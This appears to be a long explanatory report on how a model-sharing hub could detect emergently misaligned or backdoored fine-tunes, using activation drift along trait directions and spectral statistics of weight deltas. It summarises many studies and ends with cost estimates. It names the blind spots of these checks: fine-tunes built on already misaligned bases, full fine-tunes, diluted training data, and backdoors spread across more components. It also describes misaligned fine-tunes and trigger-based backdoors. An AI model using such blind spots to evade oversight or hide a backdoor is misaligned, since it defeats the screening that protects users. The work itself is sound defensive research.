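| Upload | (2.2, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.6, 1.1, 3.7) | (1.4, 1.3, 2.6) |

The shift is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.6), and the base model's average has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Let the harmlessness direction be (1, 0, 0) and the power-seeking direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The drift along harmlessness is −0.6 / 3 = −0.20. Along power-seeking it is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 3 = 0.22. Suppose that calibration has produced this rule:

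predicted rate = 30% × (power-seeking drift − harmlessness drift)

The prediction is 30% × 0.42 = 12.6%, so with a threshold of 6%, the scanner flags the upload. A harmless fine-tune on recipes might shift by (−0.3, 0.1, 0), which gives drifts of −0.10 and 0.02. Its prediction is 3.6%, so it passes, although it has also moved slightly away from harmlessness.

Nghiem's team derived the directions from the base model alone. For harmlessness, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to be safe, and five telling it to disregard safety. They combined each with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on either side. With h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ as the two averages, the direction is

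d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

They repeated this for honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. To choose the layer, they added the directions to the activations at several layers and looked for one where this strongly changed the model's answers without making them incoherent. The hub needs misaligned models only to fit the rule that turns drifts into a prediction, not for any of these steps.

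### Why misaligned fine-tunes might shift the same way

Narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, so questions about neural networks or loneliness may reveal something about a model trained on bad investment tips. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tunes and their base models on random web text and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. An AI agent given the results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tunes, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that fine-tuning shifts activations on test prompts in much the same way as on training prompts.

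A hub needs different kinds of harmful training to leave a similar trace, so a trace of the training subject is not enough. Soligo, Turner and colleagues gave the first strong evidence of a shared trace in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took the difference in average activations between a misaligned fine-tune and its base model, and compared these differences across fine-tunes on separate harmful datasets. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most of the cosines they reported were above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

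In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into many separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned fine-tune they examined. Its average increase over 44 prompts was enough to tell their misaligned fine-tunes from their aligned ones.

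In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the similarity extends to the parts of the network that produce the shift. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Then they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by how far each moved the base model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If three sets of five heads were picked at random from those 96, the chance of even one head appearing in all three sets would be less than 2%.

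The heads also affect behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers made little difference. The study is small, with one base model, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts. The medical model also generated the example answers used to define misalignment for all three, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

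All three of those datasets consist of advice, and Li's team found that other kinds of data can give very different directions. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion weights, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. The average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so those directions were nearly orthogonal. The format of the data seems to be part of the reason. When the team fine-tuned a Qwen model on odd aesthetic preferences, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.80 with the medical one, but the cosine dropped to −0.12 when they rewrote the same preferences as code. They also removed the insecure-code direction from the activations of the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, and the model became more misaligned.

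A hub that stored only a direction from bad medical advice could therefore miss a fine-tune on insecure code, the original example of emergent misalignment. The hub needs calibration data in several formats, and probably several directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on one number. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous instructions, in eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Fine-tunes with similar overall misalignment rates often differed widely in which behaviours had increased.

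### Seven directions, 36 training runs

Nghiem's team tested their seven directions on four chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each run trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples and saved 13 checkpoints (snapshots of the model). For calibration, the team used insecure code, bad medical advice, mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complies with a harmful request. They held out three datasets for the test: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Three runs for each combination of model and test dataset gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints.

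The team determined which checkpoints were misaligned by asking each one 72 open questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, so five misaligned answers out of 72 were enough. By this measure, 217 checkpoints were dangerous and 251 were safe. The check missed four of the dangerous ones (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the safe ones (2.0%). A hub would see only finished models, and the check did better on the last checkpoint of each run, where its predictions ranked every dangerous model above every safe one.

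Nghiem's team also tried simpler measurements on the same checkpoints. One was the persona vector, introduced in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The team rebuilt it by having each base model write paired answers, one as an evil character and one as a helpful character, and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. Another was the main axis of drift, the combination of the seven traits along which the calibration runs varied most. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation, and movement along it is mostly a loss of harmlessness and helpfulness and a gain in power-seeking.

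| What the check measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Drift along seven directions derived from the calibration fine-tunes | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the shift, whatever its direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |

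The persona vector catches nearly as many dangerous models as the seven traits, but it also flags a quarter of the safe ones, which is far too many for the Hub. Other ways of fitting it lowered the false alarm rate to 8.4% but missed about 15% of the dangerous checkpoints. The fourth row is the team's adaptation of Soligo's method. The team also tested the size of the weight change, which the next section covers with the other weight comparisons.

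Measuring drift along a single axis loses useful information. Two Llama checkpoints had drifted about equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on wrong professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, and the full check could use that difference. The choice of traits also matters. Checks using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and checks using seven random directions missed 43.9%.

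The figures of 1.8% and 2.0% are less certain than 468 checkpoints would suggest, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. Allowing for this, the team gives ranges of 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms. The evidence on harmless models is especially thin, because only twelve runs stayed safe to the end, and all twelve used the number sequences, which barely changed the models. These runs are a poor substitute for the role-play, translation and coding fine-tunes that a hub would have to let through.

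The false alarm rate also depends on the type of rule. The 2.0% comes from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Another tree-based method, gradient boosting, flagged 11.6% of the safe checkpoints, although the two had performed about equally well on the calibration data. A simple weighted sum, like the rule in the example above, flagged 21.1%.

### Full fine-tunes, larger models and bad starting points

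The same team then applied the check to models unlike the ones they had calibrated it on. These results matter most to a hub, since it can't choose how people train the models they upload.

| Models under test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tunes on new datasets, as above | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tunes | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with a rule from the four smaller models | 100.0% | 0.0% |
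| Qwen 2.5 14B, after its own calibration | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 14B, with a rule from the four smaller models | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tunes that started from a misaligned model | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The test on full fine-tunes used the same four base models and three test datasets. Gradient boosting did practically no better than the random forest, missing 21.5%. The check still ranked most of the dangerous models above the safe ones, but its predicted rates were too low, so many stayed under the threshold. Drift builds up over about 60 training steps with LoRA but levels off within ten when all the weights can change.

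Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% cut the misses to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms. But the team chose that threshold using the correct answers for the test models, which a hub would not have. A hub would do better to calibrate separately for full fine-tunes. Even then, some uploads would get the wrong calibration, because a LoRA adapter merged into its base model looks like a full fine-tune.

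Nearly half of the missed checkpoints (39 of 83) came from Qwen, the family behind most new derivatives on the Hub. Qwen also gave the worst result among the larger models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the team recomputed the seven directions and borrowed only the rule from the smaller models. The random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, while a weighted sum, which is a simpler rule, missed 34.5%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model of similar size, had no relative among the calibration models, yet the borrowed rule missed none of its dangerous checkpoints. The family names therefore didn't predict which of the two models the rule would work on. Even with calibration on Qwen 14B itself, the check missed 9 of the model's 55 dangerous checkpoints.

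On models that started out misaligned, the check never raised an alarm at any tested threshold from 5% to 30%. Recalibrating it on such models helped only partly. At low thresholds it flagged everything. The most balanced setting, which defined "dangerous" as a misalignment rate above 22%, missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

The likely explanation is that the check measures change, and further training may add little drift if the starting model is already misaligned. Ben's recipe model has the same problem because it inherits its misalignment from Anna's. Comparing Ben's upload with the original Qwen release should capture the missing part of the shift, but Nghiem's team did not test this. The comparison also wouldn't help if the original release was itself misaligned.

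Long training runs may cause the opposite error, where the check flags harmless models. The team trained the four models on 5,000 general instructions for 626 steps, about five times as long as in the main experiment. The models stayed harmless, but a check on the main axis alone flagged around 69% of their checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps to the calculation reduced this to zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma, but a hub will not know that number unless the publisher has included training logs. Going back to all seven traits did not reliably help. Even with the step count included, one version of the seven-trait rule flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints.

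Real uploads may also be harder to read than laboratory ones. Minder and colleagues found that the traces of training weakened considerably when they mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples. With equal parts, the agent could no longer identify what the training was about. Broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The mixing experiment used models that had learned false facts, so the result may not carry over to misalignment. Still, a hobbyist who mixes a carelessly made dataset into a large general one is a more realistic case than somebody who trains only on bad medical advice.

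Finally, none of the 115 prompts is likely to contain the phrase that sets off a model with a hidden trigger.

### How far harmless training moves a model

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, is more optimistic about a much simpler check. Syed fine-tuned four models with one to three billion weights (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on the insecure-code dataset. For each one, he subtracted the base model's average last-layer activation from the fine-tune's and used the difference as the misalignment direction. Projecting activations onto this direction separated each fine-tune from its base model with 99.6% accuracy. Syed concludes that such checks are ready for use in evaluating fine-tunes.

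The 99.6% does not support that conclusion, because Syed computed the direction and measured the separation on the same 115 prompts (a different set from Nghiem's, despite the matching number). Two models and 115 prompts give 230 activations, so 99.6% means that 229 fell on the correct side of a boundary computed using those same activations. More importantly, the test distinguishes a fine-tune from its own base model, and a hub already knows which of those is the upload. A hub needs to distinguish a misaligned upload from a harmless one, and Syed had only one misaligned fine-tune for each base.

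Syed has better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. He measured "code spillover", the number of answers containing code or insecure programming patterns when the question did not call for them. This is a narrow symptom of misalignment, but easy to count. Before fine-tuning, each model produced 4 such answers to the 115 prompts, and afterwards between 43 and 76. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned model's activations while it ran reduced that number by between 21 and 51. For three of the four models, subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. For Gemma, the fourth, the effect depended on which random direction he used.

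Syed trained another copy of the Qwen model on secure code with identical settings and found no shift in its activations. The separation was 50.0%, the same as guessing, and the effect size was 0.0. If harmless training generally left activations unchanged, a hub could flag almost any model whose activations shifted and raise few false alarms.

Nghiem's team found, however, that harmless training data can also shift a model's activations. They took a dataset of reckless sports stories, had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the same prompts, and trained the four larger models on one version or the other. Training on the reckless stories led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and training on the careful ones to rates below 0.5%. Yet the careful stories shifted Llama's activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, Qwen's 65% as far, and Mistral's and Gemma's roughly a third as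 far. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems even shifted the activations in practically the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far.

The two findings can both be true, since the experiments used different models, layers and training data. Perhaps the secure code was close to what Qwen would have written anyway, while a chat model does not normally answer with a first-person sports story. But a shift of exactly zero is surprising after training on thousands of examples. Comparing the base model with itself would give the same numbers, so it is worth confirming that the secure-code adapter was active during the test. Syed ran the secure-code control on only one model. Nghiem's team used four models and three runs of each, and a hub should plan for their finding that harmless uploads often drift, some of them a long way.

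In the sports experiment, the check based on the seven traits still worked despite this drift. Without refitting, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. All six that it missed had misalignment rates just above the threshold, between 6% and 8.4%. The check again did worst on Qwen, missing four of its eight dangerous checkpoints.

### What each base model needs

A direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only inside one model. Even the length of the list varies, with 3,584 numbers for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. Syed tried to translate directions between his four models with a learned linear map. Six of the twelve translations reduced code spillover in the receiving model, but random or unrelated directions also reduced it in all six cases, so the effect was not specific to the translated directions. The translated directions were also inconsistent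 as detectors, with accuracies from 23% to 93%.

The hub therefore has to recompute the directions and the base model's averages for every base, which takes only forward passes. Fitting the rule takes more work, because somebody has to make both harmful and harmless fine-tunes of that base and test how each one behaves. Nghiem's team showed how much the harmful ones matter by removing all the advice datasets from the calibration data and then testing on advice. The check missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the reckless sports stories remained in the calibration data, and 68.0% when those were removed too. Without the stories, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous calibration examples left and Llama had three, and the check missed every dangerous checkpoint of all three models. Mistral still had 65 dangerous examples, from code and harmful requests, and the check missed only 1.9% of its dangerous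 checkpoints.

Small changes to the procedure can also make the threshold less reliable. When the team had GPT-4.1 reword the system prompts that define the seven traits, the check ranked models almost as well as before, but its miss rate at the old threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar problem with guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations while it is in use. Updating the model can move a probe's false positive rate well away from its target even though the probe's ranking hardly changes. Resetting the threshold using known harmless prompts brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. A hub could reset its threshold in a similar way, but it would need known harmless fine-tunes, which take far longer to produce than prompts.

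In the main trait-space experiment, each base model needed twelve calibration runs, three on each of four datasets. At that rate, the 66 models in the Qwen3 series would need 792 runs. Later tests suggest a hub would also need full fine-tunes and long harmless runs, which this total leaves out. Some base models will have to wait for calibration. Their derivatives should get the result "not calibrated" in the meantime, because a rule borrowed from another base model would have passed every dangerous derivative of Qwen 14B.

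## Checks that compare weights without running the model

A forward-pass check can only measure what its prompts bring out. The weights contain everything that fine-tuning changed, including behaviour that appears only after a trigger word, and a scanner can examine them without choosing any prompts. In laboratory tests, one such check made no errors in detecting backdoored adapters. There is much less evidence on emergent misalignment, and in the one direct comparison, checking activations worked much better than checking weights.

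### The weight delta

The weight delta, ΔW, is the change that fine-tuning has made to one of the base model's matrices. For a full fine-tune, the scanner subtracts the base model's matrix from the upload's:

ΔW = W − W₀

For an adapter, the delta is simply the scaled correction (α/r) BA, so the scanner has nothing to subtract.

The simplest measurement is the size of the delta, ‖ΔW‖, which shows how far training has moved the matrix but not in which direction. For more detail, the scanner can split the delta into simpler pieces.

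A weight matrix turns each vector it receives into another vector. When a vector x arrives, the fine-tuned matrix produces what the base model would have produced, plus ΔWx. Any delta can be written as a sum of pieces that each do one simple thing:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first piece responds to one input direction, v₁, and adds to the output in one direction, u₁. Its strength is σ₁, the first singular value. The piece adds σ₁ times u₁ if the input x has length 1 and points along v₁, and adds nothing if x is at right angles to v₁. The other pieces work the same way and are listed in order of decreasing strength.

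Suppose an adapter makes a model print "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears in its input. In the simplest case, one strong piece would cause most of this behaviour. Its v₁ would match the pattern that "cf" produces in the activations, and its u₁ would push the model towards printing "HACKED".

### Singular values from a 16-by-16 matrix

Splitting a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes a lot of arithmetic, but an adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 pieces per matrix. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a standard shortcut that takes advantage of this. They first factor each thin matrix:

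B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂

Q₁ and Q₂ are as tall as the originals, with columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. R₁ and R₂ have only 16 rows and 16 columns. Substituting them gives

BA = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ

The product in brackets is a 16-by-16 matrix. Q₁ and Q₂ map vectors between the small space and the large one without stretching them, so the small matrix has the same non-zero singular values as BA. The scanner therefore decomposes a matrix of 256 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which an ordinary processor can do quickly.

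Two statistics describe how concentrated the singular values are. The top share is the largest value divided by the sum of all of them. The entropy comes from the shares p₁, p₂ and so on of all the values:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Take an adapter with singular values (8, 1, 1). The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 0.64. A second adapter has the values (4, 3, 3), which are more even:

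| Singular values | Size of the delta | Top share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 1.09 |

With three values, the entropy can't exceed ln 3, about 1.10, so the second adapter's values are almost as evenly spread as possible, while the first adapter's are mostly concentrated in one.

That one thing could be a response to a hidden trigger or a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with the same signature. The singular values don't show which it is because they leave out the directions u and v. Reversing the sign of every number in B would make the adapter push the activations the opposite way but leave its size, top share and entropy unchanged.

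### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano's team nevertheless found these statistics very good at identifying backdoored adapters. The detector computes five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, the size of the delta, the top share, the entropy and the kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme entries stand out from the rest. An adapter's score is a weighted sum of the resulting 20 numbers.

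For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 harmless adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The harmless adapters came from eight datasets covering tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering. The poisoned ones responded either to the token "cf" or to the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. The researchers then tested the detector on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and report no errors on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma-2-2B.

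The detector needs no knowledge of the trigger, an advantage over checks that depend on prompts. But the test was fairly easy. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, and the harmless ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The team also assumed that uploaders would not adapt to the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to spread the backdoor over more pieces, perhaps making it less effective.

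More importantly for a misalignment check, the team studied backdoors. A backdoor links a particular input to a particular output, so it makes sense that a few strong pieces would carry it. Emergent misalignment affects answers to many kinds of questions, and the team did not test whether it leaves a similar pattern.

Even for backdoors, the signal may not persist in larger models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters meant to detect malicious prompts, making them approve any prompt that began with a certain citation. The main weight statistic measured how much the size of the delta varied across an adapter's 196 matrices. It perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, taking less than a second per adapter on a single processor thread.

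On the 7-billion-weight version, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.65. AUC is the chance that a check gives a randomly chosen bad adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples, affected the statistic more than the poison did. Average entropy did about as poorly, with an AUC of 0.66. There were only four clean adapters, but 11 of the 19 poisoned ones scored below the highest clean one, so no threshold could have fully separated the two groups.

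Thresholds also didn't transfer between ranks. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A hub could calibrate each rank separately, since the adapter's settings include its rank, but it would have to repeat the work for each one. By contrast, when Lelle ran the adapters on prompts with many odd prefixes, the threshold from the small Qwen model still worked on the larger one.

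*Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to read another network's raw weights. The trained model detected kinds of backdoor that were not in its training data, with an AUC of 0.81 on a varied set. But the method becomes impractical for networks with more than a few million weights, and even a small chat model has more than a billion.

### What the leading direction reveals

Reading a delta's direction as well as its strength can reveal what an adapter has learned. The best evidence comes from image models. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for a way to screen adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating any images, which could itself be illegal. They trained only harmless adapters, including some that learned faces of a particular age group, and used age as a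 stand-in for the illegal content.

For each matrix, the team kept only u₁, the output direction of the strongest piece, and joined these vectors into one long list. They chose the output side because it represents what the adapter adds to the image, regardless of which word triggers it. On 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a simple classifier identified which of seven subjects an adapter had learned, with an AUC of 0.976. The AUC for distinguishing between adapters trained on children, youths and adults was 0.993.

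In a comparison of different summaries of the same deltas, the leading direction reached 0.979, the singular values 0.959 and the size in each layer 0.850. Multiplying an adapter by four left the result for age unchanged because this changes the strength of each piece but not its direction. The classifier also couldn't recover the rank, learning rate or optimizer from the directions, so its results reflected the subject and not how the adapter had been trained.

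A hub would also have to run the classifier on unrelated adapters. When Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters on other subjects, it never assigned any age group with more than 70% confidence. When they hid the age of the faces behind a trigger token, the classifier still recovered it with an AUC of 0.83. However, the team withheld details of two evasion methods that worked moderately well, and each base model needed its own classifier.

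This shows that an adapter's weights can reveal its training content, but detecting misalignment from them is harder. As with activations, identifying the training subject would not be enough, because good and bad medical advice share the same subject. The direction would have to reflect how the model has learned to treat its users. Calibration would also need labelled examples of both aligned and misaligned adapters, because looking for unusual adapters did no better than guessing on the age groups (AUC 0.49).

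### Watching activations along the new directions

Language models show a similar link between the leading directions and new behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the deltas of the two matrices in every layer that write the attention and feed-forward results back into the model's activations. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each delta, or 40 per layer.

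The steps so far don't require running the model. The next step is to run it on ordinary conversations and record the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, which gives a normal range for each direction. If a later prompt produces a value outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include that value.

In eight of nine set-ups with backdoored models, including three with full fine-tunes, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the conversations with a trigger. The triggers there included "2024" and "OpenAI", which probably also occurred often in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. A rerun with other trigger words gave a much better result.

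Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to find out what companies had taught their chat models. They ran a million conversations through three models. For each direction, they had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations had in common. Several descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emojis. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

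The method is hard for a hub to use because only the directions come from the weights. Setting the normal ranges, flagging a prompt and describing a direction all require activations, and the audit can't find a backdoor unless its trigger occurs in the conversations. The monitor also flags individual prompts rather than assessing the model as a whole, which is what a hub needs. Finding a strongest direction doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because every fine-tune has one, however harmless its training was. The method would be more useful to a company that already runs an uploaded model and wants to notice when it starts behaving unusually.

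### Weight size and emergent misalignment

The trait-space study appears to be the only published head-to-head comparison on emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues computed the size of the LoRA delta for the same 468 checkpoints on which they tested their activation check. As before, they fitted a rule to predict the misalignment rate, using either a single total for the whole adapter or a separate size for each layer.

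| What the check measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the weight delta | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the weight delta in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Activation drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The total size of the weight change is nearly useless here. It missed half of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged one in six of the safe ones. Measuring the change in each layer worked much better. That version missed 37 of 217 dangerous checkpoints, about as many as the single-axis activation check, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms.

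Even these figures are probably too favourable. For each of the two weight measurements, the table gives the result for the fitting method that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test, and a hub could not know in advance which method that would be. All the adapters also had the same rank and scaling factor and changed the same kinds of matrix. On the Hub these settings vary, as do learning rates and training times, and all of them can affect the size of the delta. A large, harmless translation adapter might easily have a bigger delta than a short fine-tune on bad medical advice.

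*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a possible reason why the size of a weight delta is a poor indicator of misalignment. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of "persona" directions. In published adapters that make this model misaligned, only 0.3% of the weight delta lay along those directions. If the important part is that small, the rest of the training will largely determine the delta's overall size.

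But the misalignment is probably not stored in this 0.3%, because the adapters stayed misaligned when Nadaf removed it. Directions that matter in the activations don't translate simply into directions in the weights. Nadaf also derived a set of weight directions from the misaligned adapters and found that the fine-tuning change was about a hundred times more concentrated there than chance would predict. Those directions might be a better target for a scanner, but Nadaf used them to study how misalignment forms, so we don't yet know whether the changes in harmless adapters are concentrated there too.

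### A test of harmful preferences

A few months before the trait-space study, Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested a weight check that does use directions. The experiment used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including ten healthy ones trained on good answers. Another 14 were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer one of them. Paul swapped the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one.

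The classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly and also distinguished the harmful group from the unhelpful group. It relied far more on directions than on size. The eight harmful adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Adapters with higher weight scores tended to comply more often (rank correlation 0.72).

These results are less impressive than they look. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise DPO, because the healthy adapters were all made by ordinary fine-tuning and the 14 altered ones by DPO. Comparing the harmful with the unhelpful group avoids this problem, but only five adapters were left for that test, and the DPO adapters shared a random seed and differed mainly in training time. The unhelpful adapters also scored close to the maximum, although they complied with only 15.3% of harmful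 requests. The score therefore seems to be a more reliable sign that an adapter has changed than that the change is dangerous.

Paul also built adapters without training, by inserting directions from the model's activations into the weights. The classifier rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. These adapters could not produce coherent text, so they are a poor model of a real attack, but a hub could hardly rely on a check that rates broken models healthiest. Because Paul trained the models directly on harmful preferences, the experiment also does not show whether a weight check can detect broad misalignment that develops from narrow training.

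### Full fine-tunes

Full fine-tunes are harder to judge from their weights. The delta can have thousands of pieces, so the 16-by-16 shortcut doesn't work. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites earlier measurements by Biderman and colleagues in which capturing 90% of a full fine-tune's change took 10 to 100 times as many pieces as a typical adapter has. A threshold for top share or entropy set on adapters would therefore mean little for a full fine-tune.

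Some of those pieces may be noise, because rounding each weight to two bytes can erase small changes or exaggerate them. Suppose random errors of about 0.0001 affect every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 delta. The errors would spread over thousands of weak pieces, the strongest with a singular value of about 0.013. A learned piece with a singular value of 0.05 would be almost four times as strong as any of these, even though its top share would be only 0.2%. The scanner should therefore compare singular values with those of random noise of the same size.

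The training method can also change the behaviour itself. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The adapter shifted the model's activations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning shifted them away from it. The size of the weight change did not explain the difference.

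This means that a hub can't calibrate a weight check on adapters and expect it to work on full fine-tunes, even when both learned from the same data. Full fine-tunes can still be misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, about 24% of its answers were misaligned. The trait-space study's norm comparison covered only adapters, so the error rates of a weight check for emergent misalignment in full fine-tunes are unknown.

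Weight deltas could still help with these uploads by showing which ones are merged adapters, so that the scanner can choose the right calibration for the activation check. If an upload is a merged rank-16 adapter, subtracting the base model's weights should leave at most 16 large singular values per matrix, and the rest should be rounding noise.

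## What scanning three million repositories would cost

A forward-pass check on a typical upload would cost a hub about five cents. Checking the few hundred thousand uploads that could go through one would take roughly $14,000 of GPU time. The larger expenses are calibrating the check for each base model and paying the people who run it. With those included, the first year would plausibly cost about $900,000.

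Nobody seems to have published the cost of this kind of scan. Nghiem and colleagues list the stages of their method that cost money but give no figures in dollars or GPU-hours. An estimate therefore has to combine published counts and rental prices with assumptions about speed, staffing and failed runs.

### Five cents for an 8-billion-weight model

A forward pass uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with N weights and a text of T tokens, that makes

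operations ≈ 2 × N × T

Take a full fine-tune with 8 billion weights and the 115 prompts from the trait-space study. Most of those prompts are a sentence long, so 50 tokens each is a generous allowance, even with the chat template. That gives 5,750 tokens, and

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 5,750 = 9.2 × 10¹³

The H100, a widely rented Nvidia data-centre GPU, has a theoretical peak of nearly 10¹⁵ such operations per second. If it reaches 40% of that, the forward passes take 0.23 seconds.

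At two bytes per weight, the model file is 16 gigabytes. A machine that reads 1 gigabyte per second takes 16 seconds to load it, about 70 times as long as the computation. The scanner also has to start a clean, isolated environment, build the model and wipe everything afterwards. If all this occupies the GPU for 60 seconds, the check costs 4.6 cents at $2.74 an hour.

The hub could cut that time in two ways. An ordinary machine can fetch the next upload while the GPU works on the current one. The scanner can also skip the later layers, because the trait-space check reads a layer only about halfway up the model. Nghiem's team used layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Using the positions in the safetensors header to read only the layers it needs, the scanner would save about half of the reading and computation.

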